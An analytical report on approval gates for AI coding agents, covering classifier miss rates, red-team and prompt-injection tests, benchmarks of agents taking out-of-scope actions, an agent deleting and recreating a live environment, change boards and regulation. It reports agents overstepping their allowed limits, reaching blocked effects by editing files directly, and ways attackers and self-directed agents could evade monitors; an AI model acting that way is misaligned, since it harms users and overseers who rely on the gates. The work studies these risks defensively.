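The gap could arise even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 100 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. If the systems flag 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto-mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without a break, which gives the safety systems more actions to flag. It also gives the agent more chances to do harm, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode would resolve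 this, but Anthropic's article gives neither.

A harder problem is that the grading model may share the classifier's typical mistake, which is to infer consent where there was none. Because of that mistake, the harmful actions the classifier allows often look authorised to a model, so the grading model could record them as explicitly requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. A careful person could estimate how often this happens by grading a sample without knowing the mode.

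### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks trying to get harmful actions past the classifier. Anthropic used the successful attempts to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

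The second set makes this good evidence that the improvement was real and extended beyond the cases Anthropic had studied, but it is much weaker evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use. As Anthropic notes, Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

The company Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could make agents do irreversible harm, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

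This result mostly reflects the agents' own resistance to the attempts. With the permission checks off, the attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's model, they succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode. Auto-review mode reduced this by about two thirds, though part of the reduction may have come from the sandbox, which Full Access removes. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

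Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If 720 independent attempts all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4% by the rule of three. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and deliberately left the limits of each request unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits.

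Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviews edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their own tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

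In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The three approvers let through 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions, and none blocked them significantly more often than acceptable ones. On these tasks, the researchers could not distinguish the gates from bureaucracy as defined at the start, but they had only 24 to 84 out-of-scope actions per product and could have missed a modest difference.

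The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a project without saying that colleagues' files should stay. A user who approves the agent's actions has an advantage over any model here, because they know what they meant.

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions to the approvers, adding one sentence to each request to name the environment, the owner and usually the part of the software the agent could touch.

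| | Misses, vague request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, vague request | False blocks, limits stated | Factor, vague request | Factor, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% | 0.9 | 12 |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% | 1.0 | 4–5 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% | 0.9 | 5 |

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the approvers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. However, the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Users writing their own would forget some limits and get others wrong.

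The database team can write the limits into the project's standing instructions, which Claude Code's classifier also reads. An instruction such as "Merge duplicate records, but never delete a customer who has placed an order" then gives the agent and the approver the same rule.

The experiment also helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably disagree about what an approver should read. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure. When requests were vague, adding tool results did not reduce misses, which went from 58% to 62%. When the limits were stated, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. Knowing who owns a file, for example, helps only if the approver also knows whose files the agent may delete. But the material these models read contained no planted instructions, and Anthropic removes tool results to guard against such instructions.

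### Blind spots a second model shares

An approver adds little if it misreads a request in the same way as the agent. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and approver, while Codex used two different models. Codex missed more than Qwen Code, so using a different model isn't enough by itself.

Switching to a stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help either. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions.

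OpenAI found another sign that its automatic code reviewer shares weaknesses with the models that write code. When the company cut the reviewer's thinking budget, performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. However, the model-written code may simply have been harder to review. The test also included only faults that people had already found, so it could not reveal faults that both people and models overlook.

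Some requests look harmless to any approver that reads only their text, like the clean-up command whose effect depended on a settings file. Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, which first runs the command in a sealed copy of the environment. With Caper, 6.9% of the tasks with harm hidden in a tool ended in harm, far fewer than with auto mode. On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the rate was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best alternative. Caper can't test actions whose effects lie outside the copy, such as sending an email to every customer.

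OpenAI warns that an agent pursuing its own goals could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues say this risk needs other methods, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

### The remaining 11%

Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objects that the classifier still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. He worries more about attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads than about accidents.

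For accidents, an 11% miss rate is a large improvement on no gate, because it leaves about one ninth of the damage. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three refusals in a row, which limits the chance to about 30% in a single session, but an attacker can reach many users at once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that refuses something once will probably refuse it again. This makes repeating a failed attack less useful, but it also means that an attack that works once may work on every user.

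Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions, which Yang and colleagues' study doesn't provide. They ran 244 cases with planted instructions on each agent, but all the out-of-scope actions came from ordinary requests, so the approvers had no successful attack to stop. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This protects even against attacks that nobody has anticipated, but it also rules out some of the work the agent could do.

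Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In its March article, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. OpenAI says that its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

Only fixed rules can guarantee that an action stays blocked. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything, the classifier will enforce the instruction, but Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. A rule in the settings that denies the deploy command stays in force.

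### Who answers for a model's approval

A model's approval leaves it unclear who made the decision, whereas a company knows who clicked "allow". The first time someone starts Claude Code with the permission checks off, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's commands, requires no such confirmation, and a user can turn it on from a permission prompt by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode". If the classifier then lets the agent delete a colleague's branches, the programmer never saw the command, and Anthropic had warned that the check could fail.

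Responsibility is clearer when a person still merges the pull request. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Under the team's principle, "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a change is responsible for it, no matter how little of it they read.

That principle becomes harder to apply as models take over the approval too. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers. The system follows the model of one at Meta that merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review, while people review the risky ones. The maintainer who submitted a change can still answer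 for it. When an agent works overnight on its own, a company has to name someone beforehand to answer for its changes, and that person should also write the limits that the agent and its approver follow. Whether a model's approval can satisfy a law that requires human oversight is a separate question.

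## How organisations come to keep gates that reject nothing

A company can name an owner for every gate and still keep some for years after they have stopped catching anything. Fatigue explains why an individual approver stops reading, but the company could notice that and fix the gate. Whether it does depends on why it added the gate, how far the approvers are from the work, what managers measure, and whom they blame when something breaks.

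### From incident to permanent gate

Companies often add an approval after a failure. In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, lost a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report quoted by Orosz (2026) in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* Amazon said that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the company then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Narrower permissions would block such a deletion every time, without relying on a reviewer to recognise the danger.

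The new approvers may know little about the work. Companies want someone independent of the author, so they often choose a senior manager or a change approval board. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, notes that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. A board member who can't judge the code can still check that the form is complete and includes a plan for undoing the change. If the board checks nothing else, it will approve a faulty change whose paperwork is in order.

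Managers can count approvals much more easily than they can count the bad changes that approvers stop. Compliance staff need evidence that somebody authorised each change, and a log of approvals provides it. AWS advises companies to record who reviewed an agent's action, when they received the request and answered it, and what they decided. With such a log, a company can report that 100% of changes had approval without knowing whether the approvers stopped any bad ones. Approvers whose managers judge them on that figure have little reason to refuse anything, since a refusal delays a project and may start an argument.

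Fear of blame probably helps to keep the gate in place, though this is inferred from incentives rather than measured. In the earlier invented example, approvers checked all 100,000 requests a year, stopped about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones, and cost the company a net $99,000. If a manager removed that gate, 100 dangerous actions a year would go ahead instead of about 86. Colleagues could blame her for any of the 100, although most would have happened anyway. Few would thank her for the savings, which would come from avoiding 100,000 small delays.

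A manager who keeps the gate takes no such risk, and after an accident can point to the person who approved the action. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

### How slow approval makes releases larger

If every release needs a form and a place on a board's agenda, developers save time by putting more changes into each one. Suppose a team makes 20 small changes a week, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If it releases them weekly, 18% of releases contain at least one serious fault, compared with 55% if it releases 80 changes together every four weeks.

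The team introduces the same number of faults whether it releases 20 changes at a time or 80, but faults are harder to find and repair in the larger release. Developers have to search 80 changes for the cause, and if they undo the whole release, they also lose the changes that worked. The larger release also has more pairs of changes that can interfere with each other, 3,160 compared with 190. A board that spends an hour on each release has three minutes per change when there are 20 and 45 seconds when there are 80.

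DORA's data supported this account. Heavyweight approval was associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. DORA describes a vicious cycle in which a company responds to those failures by requiring more approval, which lengthens the wait and encourages even larger releases. DORA also warns against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the risky ones.

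Something similar could happen at a permission prompt. A user who is tired of approving commands may tell the agent to put 20 of them into one script. The user then has only one prompt to answer, but has to find a dangerous command among the 20, and refusing the script also stops the 19 harmless commands.

### A million changes at financial firms

The best figures on how often boards reject changes come from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

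| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Major changes made up about 7% of all changes but caused about 19% of the incidents. The approval figures led the FCA to question how well boards work as a check. It suggested that many boards act more like flight control, which would mean they mainly keep changes from conflicting.

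Firms send major changes to a board because they expect them to be risky, so the 3.8% failure rate doesn't show that boards are useless. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the higher failure rate on complexity and on the difficulty of splitting major changes into smaller parts. Without a board, the rate might have been the same, or it might have been higher, at 6% for example.

The approval rate only loosely limits the share of bad changes the boards could have caught. If boards approved 90% of major changes and 68,000 went live, they rejected about 7,600. If all of those would have caused incidents, the boards stopped 7,600 bad changes and let through the 2,600 that did cause incidents, a catch rate of about 74%. If they had rejected changes at random, they would have caught 10% of the bad ones. Both figures assume that every major change went to a board and that rejected changes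 never went live.

A board that rejected nothing had a catch rate of zero at its meetings. It could still have prevented failures earlier, because developers who expect questions may test more carefully or withdraw a doubtful change. A company can look for this effect by comparing first drafts with the versions that reach the board. The benefit may be smaller with agents. Brandwine of Amazon Security points out that people fear losing their jobs and agents don't, so an agent may not prepare more carefully just because someone will check its work.

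A firm could test its board more directly if it scores each change for risk and sends those above a cut-off to the board. Changes just above the cut-off should be about as risky as those just below it, so a lower incident rate above it would suggest that the board helps. To detect a fall in the incident rate from 4% to 2%, the firm would need about 1,140 changes on each side, so several firms might have to pool their records. The comparison fails if developers lower their scores to avoid the board.

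Emergency changes caused slightly fewer incidents than other changes, although firms rushed some of the checks on them. But an emergency change often repairs an incident that is already open, so staff may not record a new one when the change goes wrong. The comparison may therefore understate what the full process adds. At some firms, emergency changes made up almost 20% of all changes. The FCA links high numbers to old technology, which breaks more often. Developers may also be using the emergency route to avoid a slow board. A firm can check this by asking someone independent to judge whether each change in a sample was urgent.

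### Evidence for and against formal approval

DORA's 2019 State of DevOps report, which covered many organisations, found that approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

The survey compared organisations that had chosen their own procedures, so it can't establish what the boards caused. An organisation with fragile systems has more reason to create a board. Suppose a board reduces the share of changes that fail at such an organisation from 20% to 15%, and 15% also fail at an organisation with sturdier systems and no board. A survey would find the same failure rate at both, even though the board prevents a quarter of the failures at the first. The evidence that boards cause delay is stronger, because waiting for approval takes time whatever the condition of the systems.

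Some of the FCA's findings favour formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Experience may have improved the older procedures, but firms tend to replace their procedures after serious failures, so new arrangements would be more common at firms with troubled systems even if the age of the arrangements had no effect on incidents. "Governance" also covers much more than boards, including who manages risks and how firms learn from failures.

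Both studies link smaller, more frequent releases to fewer failures. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. The board can then coordinate teams and decide business questions, such as whether an early launch is worth the risk. For agents, the database's owner would approve deletions, while a board would decide which kinds need her approval. DORA also found that teams performed better when they understood the approval process, so a company can improve even a slow process by explaining it.

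### What surgical checklists add

A check can prevent harm even if it stops almost nothing. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the operating team pause to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. It is meant to get omissions corrected, so the number of cancelled operations would be a poor measure of its value.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the checklist. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009) reported large improvements. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals, where checklists had become mandatory, and found no significant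 improvement.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Complications | 11% to 7% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |

The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half, is very unlikely.

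Ontario's hospitals may have complied mainly on paper. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' own reports, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If staff ticked the boxes without having the conversation, reported compliance would have been high even though operations had not changed.

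But incomplete use can't be the whole explanation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the eight hospitals improved without following every item. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites another study in which staff fully completed only 39% of 11,151 checklists and deaths still fell significantly. Patient Safety Solutions also describes a debate over whether the checklist itself helped or whether introducing it changed how the teams worked together. A legal requirement can get the checklist filled in without changing how teams work together.

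Ontario also had less room to improve, since its complication rate before the checklist was about a third of the rate at the eight hospitals. A study at a Chilean teaching hospital, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found almost 30% lower odds of death after the hospital introduced the checklist. The researchers suggest that the checklist helps most where standards of care are not yet high. A company whose agent already has narrow permissions may likewise gain less from a new gate than a company whose agent can change anything.

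Both main studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. The eight hospitals were taking part in a safety programme, which may have made staff more careful. The Ontario study covered only the three months before the change and the three months after, and could have missed slow improvement.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results elsewhere. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% while the death rate barely changed. That study compared infection rates in seven kinds of surgery. With seven independent comparisons, there is a 30% chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

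A company that copies a gate from elsewhere therefore has to measure the result in its own systems. It can also borrow the checklist's method. For example, a rule could require the agent to count the records a deletion will affect and confirm that a backup exists before requesting approval. Refusals might then fall because the requests had improved.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or view prices for six hours. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that incident and 120,000 in another on 2 March.

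The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for a meeting the following week introduced a new gate, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false". It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also told Fortune that these engineers do not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Wharton's account of the senior reviews, mentioned at the start, follows the version Amazon disputes.

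Amazon may have added approvals without making a rule specifically about AI. The internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. During that time, engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal tool and pass automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". As NDTV describes them, the rules depended on which system a change affected, not on whether AI had helped write it.

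That would fit Amazon's narrower denial about senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, reported in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. But the Financial Times also saw an earlier version of a meeting document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents. That reference was deleted before the meeting. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the sign-off rule in the briefing note ever took effect.

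According to the documents, the 5 March outage was caused by a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a digest of the Business Insider report, says that the requirement for two people to authorise changes was in some cases "either lacking or bypassed". The failure was that the change did not go through review, and nobody knows whether a reviewer would have stopped it.

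Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the reset. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that, according to The Register, the company had given no data for an independent analysis of what caused the incidents. Comparing incident counts before and after would reveal little, because the reset followed an unusually bad week. Amazon could have learned more by first applying the reset to a random half of the 335 systems and comparing minor incidents between the two halves, since severe outages are too rare to compare.

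In October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers published a memo arguing that long-term outcomes are the best measure of the company's software work (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The memo calls counts such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", mainly because they are disconnected from what matters. It also says these counts still correlate well with results, so Amazon has not abandoned them. A count of completed reviews has the same flaw when used as evidence that a gate works.

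### Giving a gate an expiry date

Amazon planned its reset to last 90 days. With a fixed end date like this, the people who want to keep a gate have to show that it works. Normally, a manager who wants to remove a gate has to argue against it and may be blamed for the next accident.

The database team could write down its gate's target catch rate, its expiry date and who will collect the evidence. Before that date, someone outside the approving team would report the catch rate, false-block rate, coverage and delay, and assess whether the gate prevents more harm than it causes. A year without accidents would not justify renewal, because an unnecessary gate would have the same record. If the gate missed its target, the team could fix it and set a shorter deadline, or replace it with narrower permissions or a better way to undo mistakes.

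For an action that nobody can undo, the agent's permission to take it should expire instead of the gate. Otherwise, if people forget the gate's expiry date, the agent could delete live customer records without anyone checking. Withdrawing the permission also gives the people who want the agent to do this work a reason to collect the evidence.

The period has to be long enough for a useful test. If 1% of requests are planted tests, a gate with 4,000 requests a quarter produces 40 tests, about enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 50%. A gate with 400 requests a quarter would need two and a half years to produce as many. A company can test a gate that gets few requests, such as a change approval board, by giving its members the paperwork for old changes they have not seen before. If half of those changes caused incidents that the paperwork should have revealed, the company can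 count how many the members reject. Members will probably do better than usual because they know it is a test, so a poor score would be a serious warning.

Standing permissions need expiry dates too, since they let actions bypass the gate. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. For riskier operations, it recommends either forbidding standing permissions or requiring someone to reconfirm them at set intervals.

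Renewing gates can become a formality too. A committee that has renewed every gate for three years may be no more careful than a board that has approved every change. Writing down the required catch rate in advance helps, because the committee would have to overrule its own standard to renew a gate that fell short of it.

### Warning signs between renewals

A team can watch its logs for signs of trouble before the expiry date. A long run without refusals is weak evidence of trouble if dangerous requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver has a 61% chance of refusing none in 500 requests, but only a 5% chance of refusing none in 3,000.

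Very fast approvals are more informative. A 120-word request takes about 30 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a much faster approval suggests that the reviewer didn't read it all. Silent approvals, such as those at the company He and colleagues studied, are harder to interpret, but a rising share of them for large or complicated changes would be worrying.

Scores on planted tests also vary by chance. If approvers catch 80 of 100 planted requests in one quarter and 70 in the next, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if their true catch rate had not changed. For a fall from 80 to 65, that chance is less than one in 50.

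| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | Refusals per 1,000 requests | Dangerous requests are rare, or people fix them before submission | Run planted tests and compare early drafts with submitted requests |
| Decisions faster than reading time | Share of requests approved sooner after opening than anyone could read them | The approver had already studied the request elsewhere | Ask approvers to explain a random sample of fast approvals, and compare catch rates for fast and slow decisions |
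| Approvals without comment | Share of approvals with no comment, grouped by size and risk of the change | The request was clear and needed no comment | Have the system's owner review a random sample again without seeing the first decision |
| Falling planted-test scores | Catch rate each quarter, with its confidence interval | The new tests were harder, or the fall was chance | Repeat the tests with the earlier mix of difficulty and more cases |
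| Rising bypass | Share of actions that should have passed the gate but did not, including emergencies and standing permissions | There were more real emergencies, or the team deliberately exempted safe actions | Have someone independent judge a sample of the bypasses, and check whether they rise when the gate is slow |

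## What laws and auditors ask of human approval

A company that sees these warning signs is usually free to repair or remove the gate, unless a law or an auditor requires a person to approve the action. Legislators wrote most of these rules for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, so few of them cover an agent that edits code or cleans up a database.

| Rules | Do they cover an ordinary coding or office agent? | Is a logged click enough? | Do they require evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
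|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rarely | No | Not expressly |
| EU and UK data protection law | Only if it makes significant decisions about people | No | Not in the law, though UK guidance suggests a test |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Yes, but it is voluntary | No | It recommends audits of oversight |
| Controls over financial reporting | Only if it can affect the accounts | No | In effect, yes |

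### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight is law but does not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a July amendment moved the start date for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The high-risk list covers only some uses of AI in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes. An agent that fixes bugs or merges duplicate customer records will normally fall outside it. But the classification depends on how a company uses a system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.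 An office agent could move from the first group to the second as soon as a manager tells it to rank 200 job applications. The company should therefore record why it considers the agent low-risk and which uses would change that.

The amended text in the European Commission's online *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

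A logged click shows that somebody answered, but not that they had any of these things. Neither article sets a catch rate or expressly requires a company to test whether its reviewers notice errors. A regulator could interpret the word "effectively" as requiring such a test, but none has had to decide yet because the duty doesn't apply until the end of 2027.

The clause on automation bias offers less protection than it appears to, because people can know about a risk and still approve actions without reading them. In the survey of developers described earlier, those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review. A company could train every reviewer about automation bias, record their attendance, and still catch the same share of bad actions as before.

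Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Two poor reviewers can still miss most errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%, and they would catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

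### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An agent that closes customers' accounts for suspected fraud might make such decisions, unlike one that reformats phone numbers. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the current text.

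In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that companies can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies an automated result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

This is close to the definition of bureaucracy given at the start, so an approval gate without meaningful review can create a legal problem as well as a practical one. A court might find that decisions the company recorded as human were automated.

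Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

The UK changed its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK permits more such decisions than the EU does, but the company must generally inform the people affected, let them contest the decision and give them access to a person who can intervene.

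The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Agreement alone proves little, because reviewers should nearly always agree with a very accurate system. In its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO has also suggested a better check it calls "mystery shopping", in which the company gives reviewers deliberately misleading data and observes whether they reject the system's answer. The ICO offers this planted test as an option and sets no pass mark.

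### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but of all these rules it fits an ordinary coding or office agent best, because it is specifically about agents. It advises organisations to decide in advance where a person must approve, and gives four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set.

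The database team's gate already covers irreversible deletions. The trigger for unusual behaviour would add a case the team might have overlooked. If the agent normally merges about 50 pairs of records at a time and then tries to merge 5,000, a person should review the request, even though the team can undo a merge.

The framework also recommends approval requests that are easy to understand, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Merely recording that someone clicked "approve" would not satisfy this advice. But the framework lets organisations choose how to audit, so one could simply count approvals and report that oversight was complete.

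### Financial controls

Accountants have long used segregation of duties, which means that the person who makes a payment or a change cannot also approve it. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors test those controls at larger companies. These controls cover a coding agent if it can change software that feeds the accounts, such as a billing system, and an office agent if it can add suppliers or prepare payments.

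Agents make it easier to break the rule by accident. A developer might tell an agent to change how the billing system rounds invoices and then approve the change. The log shows two accounts, the agent's and the developer's, but one person controlled both. GitHub closes this gap for pull requests by barring people from approving changes their own agent wrote. For other actions, an auditor has to trace both the instruction and the approval back to a person.

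Auditors must also check that a control works in practice and that whoever performs it has the necessary authority and competence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, said in a 2013 practice alert that checking for a sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control was effective.

Auditors often repeat a sample of reviews themselves, which works poorly when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor re-examines 25 approvals from a gate where 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Even if the approver never reads anything, there is a 98% chance that the sample contains no dangerous request. The auditor would then agree with all 25 approvals and might conclude that the gate works. The auditor would learn much more from the results of planted tests.

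### What companies told NIST

NIST, the US standards body, opened a consultation in January 2026 with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, report that it drew more than 80 substantive responses. Several companies, including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta, wanted people to approve consequential actions, with closer oversight as the agent's autonomy and the stakes increase. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Microsoft argued that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

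Anthropic (2026) warned NIST of "consent fatigue" when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It wanted to shift oversight towards reviewing plans, having the model ask when it is uncertain, and flagging irreversible actions, while keeping approval of single actions where it is still useful. Anthropic conceded that reviewing a plan is useful only if people can read it, and that a model often lacks the information to tell what makes an action consequential in a particular company. It reported that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest. This suggests that the model detects some of its own uncertainty, but doesn't show that it stops before dangerous actions.

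*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an adapted version of Perplexity's response, also warns that frequent prompts lead users to approve without careful review. It proposes that users set a risk threshold and that the agent request confirmation only above it. Another proposal is for agents to learn when to ask from a user's past approvals. This could make the problem worse, because a user who had approved everything without reading would teach the agent never to ask.

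Perplexity calls human confirmation and fixed lists of permitted tools the most mature kind of safeguard, and says both are deterministic. Human confirmation is deterministic only in that the program will always stop the agent. Whether the person then refuses a dangerous action depends on their attention and knowledge, a weakness Li and colleagues describe a few pages later.

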